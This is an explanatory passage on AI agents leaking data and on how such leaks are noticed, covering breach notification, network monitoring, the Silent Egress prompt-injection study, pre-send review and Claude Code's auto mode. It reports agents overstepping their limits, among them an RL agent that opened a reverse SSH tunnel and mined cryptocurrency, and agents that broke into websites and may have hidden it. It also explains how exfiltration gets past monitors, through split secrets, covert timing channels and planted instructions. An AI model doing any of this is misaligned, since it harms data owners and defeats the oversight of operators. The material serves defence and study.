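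The time limit for notifying the authority starts when the controller learns of the breach. Suppose an agent uploads a customer file to the wrong server on 1 July, and the company finds out on the morning of Tuesday 17 November. It has until Friday morning to notify the authority, even though the recipient has already had the file for 139 days.

The notification must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences, and what the controller has done about it. The controller may supply the details in stages. A company whose agent leaked the file needs a record of what the agent sent. If the company restored the agent from an earlier snapshot, it may have erased the only such record.

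Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected, without undue delay and in plain language, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It sets no deadline in hours and allows three exceptions.

The first exception covers data that the recipient can't read, for example because the controller had encrypted it. It may apply when an agent uploads an encrypted backup without the key. If the encryption is strong enough, the controller may not need to notify the regulator either. Encryption in transit, such as HTTPS, doesn't qualify.

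The second exception applies if the controller has since acted to make sure that the high risk is no longer likely to occur. Revoking a leaked credential can achieve this. If an agent leaks the password to a patient database, and the hospital cancels it and can show from reliable logs that nobody used it, the patients probably don't need a warning. If the agent leaked the records themselves, the hospital would find it much harder to show that the exception applies. It might succeed if the recipient was a long-standing supplier who promptly confirmed deletion. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepts in its guidelines that a controller may consider its trust in such a recipient when it assesses the risk.

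Under the third exception, a controller that would need disproportionate effort to contact everyone individually can make a public announcement instead.

A company that handles data on a controller's behalf, as a model host often does, must inform the controller without undue delay once it becomes aware of a breach. This chain of duties starts only when somebody notices the breach, and the three breached hosts in Moore's experiment had not noticed theirs. ENTER.CO reports that a configuration error at Novita, another model host, sent some customers' requests to the model developer MiniMax for 167 days, from 28 May to 11 November 2026.

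On 22 November, after Moore's report, the aggregator OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had notified all potentially affected customers, removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 model endpoints, some only as a precaution. It didn't name the three providers, and still hadn't by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). ENTER.CO identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but OpenRouter's announcement only lists these companies as having published their own notices.

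Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* advises anyone who has sent secrets through third-party hosts since July to rotate them. A customer whose agent included a working key in a prompt on 15 July might not have heard of the problem until 22 November, 130 days later. Even if he then revoked the key within an hour, a thief could have used it throughout that time.

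## What monitoring sees, and when

How soon anyone notices a leak depends largely on where they look. A request can leave traces in the agent's final answer, the harness's log of commands, the machine the agent works on, the network, the servers of the company that runs the model, and the recipient's server. These records contain very different information, and people usually read them only after the data has been sent.

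### Six places to look

In the 10:04 upload, an agent sent a test report containing a database password to the wrong server. Its final answer, which is the only part many users read, might be "I've uploaded the report to the results server." That answer doesn't give the server's address. It doesn't mention the password either, possibly because the agent never opened the report. The model could also have left out the upload altogether. A final answer is text written by the model, so it is weak evidence of what the machine did.

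The command log is better evidence, because the harness writes it. It records the curl command with its destination, so a reviewer who knows the right address can spot the wrong one, but it doesn't record the file's contents. If the agent had run a script from the project, the log might show only the script's name, and the reviewer would have to read the script to learn that it contacted a server. The log can also miss requests that the harness makes on its own, such as fetching a preview of a link the user has pasted.

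On the machine itself, the operating system can record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they connect to. Here the record would show curl opening `test-report.html` and connecting to an outside server. It would also cover scripts, since a script normally has to go through the operating system to open a file or a connection. But it misses requests sent from other machines, such as the one in the ShadowLeak attack, which came from OpenAI's cloud.

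An agent with administrator rights could also alter a log on its own machine, so *Airlock* (2026), a design for confining agents, passes every file access and network connection through a separate protected virtual machine, which logs them. It anchors these records in an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes, so the evidence survives even if someone later takes over the virtual machine. The records give an investigator a short list of files that the agent read before contacting a server, though they don't prove that any of those files was sent there.

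The company that runs the model can see everything the model reads and writes, including its commands and any written reasoning before them. It can also compare sessions across many customers. It can't see what a script did unless the harness sends back the script's output, and under a zero-retention agreement it may have little left to examine a week later. It rarely knows which recipients a customer considers entitled to the data.

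The recipient's server has the whole request in readable form, along with the network address it came from. The server's operator usually doesn't know who ran the agent or what its task was. An operator who is stealing data won't report receiving it, and an honest one may never read the log.

Outsiders can sometimes read the log of agents' requests. Fortune (2026) describes agents that requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The requests contained one user's access key and the agents' queries for FBI crime data, and both appeared in a public log. The log helped researchers trace the agents but also exposed the key to every other visitor.

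### What encryption hides

A company's network team can watch the traffic between the agent's machine and the internet. With HTTPS, however, only the two ends of the connection can read the contents, as Freedom to Tinker's *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* explains. For the post to the team's chat channel, the network team would see this much:

| Usually visible on the network | Hidden by encryption |
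|---|---|
| The server's numerical address | The method, GET or POST |
| The host name, `hooks.example.com` | The rest of the address, including the secret string |
| The time and length of the connection | The headers, including any credentials |
| Roughly how much data went each way | The message |

The name lookup and the start of the TLS handshake usually carry the host name unencrypted. The network team can therefore tell that the agent contacted the chat service, but not whether it posted to its own team's channel or to a stranger's workspace on the same host.

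The number and sizes of packets also remain visible, as Backes, Doychev and Köpf point out in *Preventing Side-Channel Leaks in Web Traffic*. These details can help a defender notice, for example, that an agent that normally sends a few kilobytes at a time has just sent 50 megabytes. An eavesdropper can use them too. Freedom to Tinker reports on research showing that popular web applications can reveal users' private data to someone on the network, even over secure connections. A third party may therefore also learn something from an agent's traffic to a legitimate server.

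To see more, a company can set up its egress proxy to decrypt the agent's traffic. The company first creates its own certificate authority, which issues certificates, and adds it to the authorities that the agent's machine trusts. When curl tries to connect to the chat service, the proxy answers instead, with a certificate it has just made for the service's host name. Curl accepts the certificate because a trusted authority signed it. The proxy decrypts the request, inspects it, and sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

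Such a proxy can read everything in the right-hand column of the table. It could find the database password in the test report, which the command log doesn't contain. But it also handles every credential the agent uses, so anyone who breaks into the proxy gets them all. Some programs accept only one certificate and stop working behind the proxy, so companies often exempt them from inspection.

The proxy also can't read data that was encrypted before sending. Borders and Prakash write in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* that data loss prevention systems stop unsophisticated leaks but are "fundamentally unable to identify encrypted or obfuscated information leaks". This limitation matters less for agents that leak by carelessness, because they have no reason to disguise the data. But an undisguised leak can still be hard to recognise. The PixelLeak images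 were ordinary screenshots, and a program that searches for text would find none in them unless it could also recognise text in images.

### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's final answer conceals what the agent has sent. The researchers, who work at eBay, built their agent on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, and ran everything on local machines with invented data.

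The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The harness fetched the page and added its text to the model's input, which already contained the secret data. The page contained a planted instruction, presented as a routine check, to send the secret to another server. That server recorded what arrived, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's account. A run counted as egress if at least one request reached the server.

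Lan and colleagues varied where the instruction appeared on the page (in the title, the description, the body or the text of a link), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction was to send the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in all.

The agent sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 attack runs (88.1%). The final answer looked harmless in 95% of these successful attacks, so anyone who checked only the answers would have missed about 400 of them. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

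The instruction's position made little difference when the agent had to send the secret in one piece. The published results add up to 238 successes in 240 runs. When the agent had to split the secret, it sent something in 185 of 240 runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions compete with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and that each extra step gives the model another chance to fail.

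Splitting a secret across requests can get it past filters, because many filters look at one request at a time and a few characters of a key don't look sensitive. The researchers measured this with Leak@k, the share of runs in which sensitive information appears in at least one of the first k requests. Leak@1 fell from 0.967 for whole secrets to 0.263 for split ones, a drop of 73%.

The reported Leak@3 for split secrets is 0.158, which can't be right under this definition. The first three requests include the first, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1, which is reported as 0.263. That 0.263 is also puzzling, because the definition counts any fragment of the secret and 77% of the split runs sent something to the server. One would expect Leak@1 to be much closer to 0.77. The scoring software may have failed to recognise short fragments. Splitting plausibly hides a secret from a filter that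 checks single requests, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The results also don't include how often all four pieces arrived, which an attacker would care about most.

The researchers then compared defences, using a direct link, an instruction in the page's body and an unsplit secret. They ran each version 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send | Runs with egress |
|---|---|---|
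| None | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. The stricter version here prohibited following instructions from web pages, but the model still followed them in two-thirds of the runs. The allowlist gives the clearest result in the table. The planted instruction worked on the model and the agent tried to send the secret every time, but the software always refused because the server wasn't on the list.

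The other filters' results are weaker evidence because those filters closely matched the test. The address filter blocked any path containing "collect", and the paper's example attack sends data to a path named "collect". The word filter blocked "secret" and "api_key", which both occur in the paper's sample key. A real key is usually a random string that contains neither.

The drop in attempts is also hard to explain. The filters act after the model has written its request, so they shouldn't affect whether the model tries. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with the word filter and to zero with the randomness filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but they don't describe anything that would have revealed the filter to the model. The randomness filter blocks values with more than 4 bits of entropy per character, a measure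 of how varied the characters are. Their sample key has about 3.85, so it would not have triggered the filter.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favored the attacker. They tested one small model, put the secret directly into its input and gave it almost no safety instructions, so their 88% figure is not an estimate for commercial agents. They argue that larger models might do worse because they follow instructions more reliably, including planted ones. AE Studio's forum test gives some reason to doubt this, since most of the leaks there came from cheaper models.

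They also describe egress as a very clean signal because none occurred in the control runs. But the harmless pages didn't contain the attacker's address, so the agent couldn't know where to send anything. A working agent contacts dozens of servers for good reasons, and a monitor watching all that traffic will raise false alarms. The experiment does show that an agent can leak a secret and still produce a good summary, so checking the summary can't replace checking the requests.

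### How late an alert comes

A 50-kilobyte file contains 400,000 bits, so a connection that carries 20 million bits per second sends it in 0.02 seconds once the two machines have connected. If an alert arrives one minute after the transfer starts, the transfer ended more than 59 seconds earlier.

The amount that leaves before somebody cuts the connection is easy to estimate:

data sent = connection speed × delay

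If it takes 60 seconds to stop an upload running at 20 Mbit/s, 1,200 megabits (150 megabytes) will already have been sent. Nearly every document, password file and customer list an agent is likely to handle is smaller than that, so it would have been sent in full. One minute is optimistic, because the delay includes the time a person takes to read the alert and act on it.

Alerts can still interrupt very large transfers. A 10-gigabyte database would take about 67 minutes to send over the same connection, so stopping it after one minute would keep more than 98% of the data from leaving. Alerts can also stop repeated leaks, as in the case of the agent that read its company's passwords in ten separate sessions.

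For a small file, a late alert can only shorten the exposure. This helps if the file contains a credential the owner can cancel. But for the keys stolen from decoy servers, an alert after a minute would have been too late to prevent the first attempt to use them.

An alert can prevent a leak only if something suspicious happens before the request. This is often possible with agents because many models write out their reasoning before they act. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that nobody was monitoring this reasoning in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the attack, but it made this estimate when it already knew what to look for. A monitor in daily use would have had to pick out the same warning from everything else the agents wrote, but if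 it had, the staff would have had a day to act instead of 0.02 seconds.

### Measuring how much leaves

Since a filter can't recognise disguised data, another approach is to measure how much information leaves, regardless of content. Total traffic is a poor measure because most of an ordinary request contains nothing new to the recipient. *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009) addresses this problem. Borders's patent application from the same year, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, outlines the solution. The software it describes discounts anything that repeats earlier traffic or follows from outside information, such as the rules of HTTP or an earlier message from the server, and counts only the remainder.

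Suppose an agent reads a page of documentation and follows one of its links. The request may be 400 bytes long, but its headers are the same as in the previous request, and its path is copied from a link the server had just sent. Apart from its timing, the request reveals only which link the agent chose, which is at most six bits if the page had 64 links. But if the agent writes a sentence and adds it to the address, the monitoring software counts the sentence because it can't predict it.

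On real web browsing, the method discounted 98.5% of the bytes, which would leave about 15 kilobytes per megabyte of requests. A leaked 50-kilobyte file is only 5% of a megabyte, so it could easily go unnoticed in the total, but it is more than three times the size of what remains. Encrypting the file wouldn't help the sender, because encrypted bytes are unpredictable and the software counts them in full. Splitting it wouldn't help either if the software adds up all the requests.

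The 98.5% figure comes from people browsing the web in the 2000s, and agents' traffic is different. An agent writes many search queries and messages that the software can't predict. The software could discount the earlier conversation, which the harness resends to the model's provider at each turn. But each file the agent opens would count as new information, even though the company has agreed to send it. A useful limit would probably have to treat each destination separately.

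The count also doesn't measure how valuable the information is. A 128-bit encryption key takes up only 16 bytes, which would go unnoticed among 15 kilobytes of harmless remainder. This kind of measurement is therefore much better at detecting a leaked database than a leaked password.

### Why no monitor covers every channel

All of these methods watch particular routes. In a 1973 paper on what he named the confinement problem, the computer scientist Butler Lampson explained why a list of routes is hard to complete. He imagined a customer who lets somebody else's program process confidential data and wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to the program's owner.

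The customer can block the obvious routes, which are files and messages. But the program may also have to send its owner a bill, and it could hide information in the amount. It could also vary how hard it works, so that a second program on the same computer can detect the slowdowns and decode them. Lampson called a route like this last one, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel.

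Anything that a program can influence and an outsider can observe may carry information. To cover every channel, the designer of a monitor would have to know all such effects, including those that depend on the hardware or on other companies' servers. Checking the known channels won't reveal one that the designer has missed.

An agent can also send data through traffic that the monitor has approved. Suppose it may fetch only one fixed page, once a minute, but can choose the second within each minute. Each fetch can then convey up to log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, to someone who reads the server's log and knows the code. In theory, 22 fetches would be enough to send a 128-bit key. A monitor could record every request correctly and still show nothing unusual.

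*Airlock* argues that controlling storage and network connections is enough, because all communication with the outside takes one of these forms within its threat model, the set of attacks the design is meant to withstand. This holds for ordinary requests, but a message encoded in the timing of permitted connections would get through, and the ledger would list only the permitted connections. Lan and colleagues likewise left out timing, as well as name lookups, and tested only HTTP.

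How much covert channels matter depends on the cause of the leak. A covert channel is slow and needs a recipient who knows the code, so it suits a determined attacker who wants something small, like a key. An agent that publishes screenshots to finish a task uses the most convenient route, which a monitor can usually see. Lampson's argument rules out a guarantee of complete coverage, but most leaks documented so far went through ordinary requests.

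### Who noticed in practice

*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's paper on an agent model named ROME, describes an incident that network monitoring detected first. It happened during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Early one morning, the cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

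The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the firewall alert times with its records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The team then found in the model's logs that the agent had started the commands responsible, without being prompted to and though the tasks didn't require them.

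In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This encrypted connection starts inside a network and lets an outside machine reach back in, past a firewall that blocks incoming connections. The firewall could raise an alarm without reading any contents, but it couldn't show that an agent was responsible. That evidence was in the command logs, which apparently nobody had searched for such behaviour before the alerts. The paper doesn't establish whether any data left through the tunnel.

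According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, the UK's AI Security Institute began investigating one of its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model when it saw traffic leaving the test environment for Tor, a network that conceals where its users connect. Tor hid the destination, but the use of Tor was itself unexpected there.

In both cases the agents worked in a closed setting where such traffic stood out. On the public web, one more automated visitor is much less conspicuous. For example, bots accounted for 65% of the most resource-consuming traffic on the Wikimedia Foundation's sites in 2025, according to the foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). The foundation looked for OpenAI's agents only after other organisations had disclosed similar activity.

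The foundation published its findings on 5 October 2026, 145 days after the partial outage to which the agents may have contributed, which Januschewsky dates to 13 May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that agents had used its sites to coordinate. It complained that investigating the activity and attributing it to anyone was difficult and laborious, and asked AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify. Even with the foundation's logs, the cause of the outage remains unsettled, and OpenAI has not independently verified that its agents contributed, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

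OpenAI ran both the models and the tests, so it was in a much better position to see what its agents were doing, but it still found out late. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI’s models accessed public US census, SEC data*, it discovered many of the incidents while widening the investigation it had begun after the attack on Hugging Face. In late September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations and expected its review to take months. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the huge amount of data in the activity logs.

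Even after OpenAI found a problem, its warning could still take days to reach the right department. On 18 June, OpenAI's models broke into an Australian government website for health statistics. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, which relays Financial Times reporting, quotes Australia's prime minister as saying that OpenAI emailed a public address on 10 September. The email took another five days to reach the government's cybersecurity department, 89 days after the break-in.

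Outside investigators have less information. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours tracing the agents' activity from public data alone. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company found agents had accessed data from 55 websites between March and 20 September, and that most of this data was public.

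Some of the agents' methods left records that were erased or inaccessible, and Majid and colleagues concluded that public information alone could not rule out access to sensitive data. Antena 3 reports that one of the company's founders thinks the agents may have used these methods to hide their activity, but the investigators couldn't determine whether this was intentional.

Better evidence probably exists but is not public. Majid told the Financial Times that OpenAI has the main access to its agents' reasoning logs, while the affected organisations hold some records of their own. The SEC, the American securities regulator, says the agents obtained no private information from it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic did not respond to requests for comment.

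## Checking a request before it is sent

An alert one minute after the 10:04 upload came too late, because the wrong server already had the whole report. In a pre-send check, a person or program decides whether to allow a request before the software sends it. As in the output commit problem, the software has to wait before sending, but here it waits for approval rather than for a log to be written.

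### What the check compares

Suppose the developer had asked for an upload to the company's internal results server, and the agent wrote a curl command with the wrong address. A pre-send check could go like this:

1. The harness receives the command but doesn't run it yet.
2. The checker looks at the destination. The server is outside the company, and the developer never mentioned it.
3. The checker opens the report and finds a database password in it.
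4. The checker compares the destination and the contents with the developer's instructions. He wanted the report on the internal server, and nothing he wrote covers sending a password to anyone.
5. The checker releases the request, refuses it or passes it to a person. Here it refuses, and the harness gives the agent the reason, so the agent can correct the address and take out the password.

The software must then send exactly what the checker reviewed. If the test program rewrites the report after the approval, the approval does not cover the new version, and the check has to start again.

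Simple permission rules can handle step 2 but not step 3. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), which compares written security rules for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls, notes that a permission rule can match a command, a file path or a domain. Such rules can't express "never commit secrets" because they don't inspect content.

Step 4 is hard for software that can't interpret ordinary language. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 test runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient only in free text, which the system's allowlist did not use.

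Sometimes the request looks harmless even to someone who reads all of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Some steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are fine, so the checker can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

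Their software therefore records which inputs went into each file. A new file's record includes everything the agent used to write it, along with the sources of those inputs, even if the agent copied only a little. When the record is incomplete, the software returns "unknown", and its strict version blocks the action as it would a known violation. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a test. For one agent, it cut the share of runs with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%.

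### When a check is worth its cost

Holding every request for a careful review would make most agents useless. A simple rule for choosing is to hold a request when

p × L × q > c

where p is the chance that the request is a harmful leak, L is the loss if it is, q is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c is the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the leaks that the reviewer misses still happen, so the expected loss is pL(1 − q), plus the cost c. The review saves pLq and is worthwhile if that is more than c.

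If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking data and a leak would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $5 per request. A review that costs $0.50 breaks even if the reviewer catches 10% of leaks. A perfect reviewer would save the full $5 per request, but one who catches 5% of leaks would save only $0.25, which is less than the review costs.

Having a person review a request realistically costs about half a dollar. In a user study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with an ordinary approval prompt and 33.2 seconds with one that explained the consequences. At $60 an hour, that comes to about $0.27 and $0.55. These figures exclude the agent's waiting time and any legitimate requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake.

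In the rule, the loss L depends on what the owner can still do after a leak. It is usually smaller for a password, which he can cancel, than for a medical record.

### False alarms

A checker can catch nearly every harmful request and still be wrong about most of the requests it holds. Suppose agents at a large company try to send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the checker holds 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the others. It then holds 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

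| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that share to only 0.99%, because harmless requests are so much more common. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to 8.7%.

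Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on how they are handled. If a person spends 33.2 seconds on each one, reviewing them all takes about 93 hours. At the prices above, review still costs much less than the expected losses from the flagged requests. A flagged request has about a 1 in 106 chance of being a harmful leak, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the check, so the expected loss per alarm is about $470.

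The person sees about 105 false alarms for each real one. If he gets used to approving requests and stops only 5% of the real leaks, about 90 of the 95 that the checker found will still go out. Automatic refusal would have stopped them, but it would also have refused 9,999 harmless requests. Those refusals do little harm if the agent can try another way, but they are a serious problem if each one ends an overnight job.

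### How well people review requests

In *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025), Anthropic warned that constantly clicking "approve" on Claude Code's permission prompts can cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention. Anthropic had added a sandbox where commands could run without asking for permission, which reduced prompts by 84% in the company's own use. That figure measures how many prompts the sandbox made unnecessary, but not how carefully people read the rest.

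Anthropic has since reported that users approve 93% of prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. These rates don't by themselves show that users are careless, because if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.99% of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled test that gives much better evidence. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the research firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

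If the expected loss is $5 per request, a reviewer who catches 17% of harmful requests saves an average of $0.85 per request, which justifies a review costing $0.50. If the same reviewer's catch rate falls to 5% by the afternoon, the saving drops to $0.25, which is less than the review costs.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. These caveats do less to explain the decline during a session, which agrees with older research on habituation, the weakening of a response when a stimulus repeats. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites an experiment in which people's attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition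 Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes the same weakening in brain scans.

*When information security depends on font size* reports that habituation can also spread to new warnings that resemble familiar ones. A person may therefore pay little attention to a prompt about sending customer data to a stranger if it looks just like the previous 50 prompts about running tests.

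Better information does help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on agents' requests. Half of the requests were harmful, and each volunteer used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
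| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from spelling out the consequence could be due to chance. Half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which gave them good reason to be suspicious, and each volunteer made only 12 decisions. Somebody who sees one harmful request in 10,000 will probably do much worse.

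Many real prompts give the user little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does.

Users could instead settle such questions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people with no professional background in software. They supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including sending or publishing information.

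This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When prompted, they mostly said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, uses a second model to review actions before they run. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it became the default on several plans in August 2026 and on every plan by 12 November, although sessions run from scripts still start with manual approval.

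Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Shell commands, web fetches and calls to outside services go to a fast filter, which answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again, reasoning step by step before it decides. If the model blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user what to do.

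The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of tools. The explanations could persuade the reviewer to approve a command, and tool output is where planted instructions usually arrive. As a result, the reviewer may not see what an upload contains. In the 10:04 example, it would get the address and the file name but not the password, which is in a report written by the test program. The reviewer could still object to an unfamiliar server, but if the user trusted the server, the password would probably be sent.

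Anthropic measured error rates on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Exfiltration missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The synthetic exfiltration attempts included POST requests containing sensitive data, and web addresses with credentials hidden in them.

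If these rates held for the million requests above, the full check would stop 94 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly block about 4,000 harmless ones. The fast filter alone would stop 98 but wrongly block about 85,000. Even with the full check, only about 2% of blocks would be correct. Anthropic considers this acceptable because the agent usually has to retry only once after a wrong block.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to careless leaks, but also the least certain. It corresponds to about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user wrote permitted it.

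In the study of paid testers, auto mode did much better than the testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so asking them as well would have added little.

Anthropic has since tightened the check. Exfiltration is now among the actions the reviewer should never approve, so a user who wants it must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The check also determines whether a code upload is going to a public or private destination. In one internal case, after an upload to a company drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, much as the PixelLeak agents had done with screenshots, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

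Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases. Anthropic then made changes that cut the reviewer's miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never had access to some of the second-round attacks, so the improvement is less likely to have come only from tuning the reviewer to known examples.

Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against Anthropic's newest models. None succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with no check, so the test can't show that auto mode made much difference.

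### Other tests of automated review

The effect of a check is easier to see in the same experiment's results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. The attackers had prepared their texts against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its check.

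OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that does this check when the main agent asks to do something outside its sandbox. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, this reviewer receives tool outputs and can look up missing context, though it rarely does. It is therefore more likely to notice what a file contains, but it is also exposed to any instructions planted there.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how seldom an automated reviewer has to intervene. Of 10,000 typical agent actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven, and the agent has to stop and ask its user in only three cases. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, including unintended data transfers, and 99.3% of prompt injections that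 tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead it.

Results are much worse when the user's permission is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode with 128 vague or risky requests, such as cleaning up old files when some belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%). Many were edits to project files, which it doesn't review. But it also allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review, and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

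Ji and colleagues did not test exfiltration, and they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so their rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But careless leaks often involve the same kind of judgement, as when Cyberhaven's agents had to decide which internal information a public report could include.

A reviewer's answer can also vary from one attempt to the next. Cursor, which built a similar check for its code editor, ran each test case repeatedly to find any that its reviewer allowed on some runs and blocked on others. If each attempt at exfiltration had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 16% after three attempts and 44% after ten. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is a good reason to stop an agent after a few refusals.

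### Reserving review for irreversible actions

Since people tire of prompts, it seems sensible to save their attention for actions that nobody can undo. These may be rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each review cost $0.50, reviewing a million actions would cost $500,000. Reviewing only 0.8% of them would cost $4,000 and require 8,000 prompts.

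The 0.8% figure is a rough estimate. Claude judged each call from its immediate context, and Anthropic couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons. The company also couldn't tell real actions from tests. Its figure for human involvement, 73% of calls, is an upper limit because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none.

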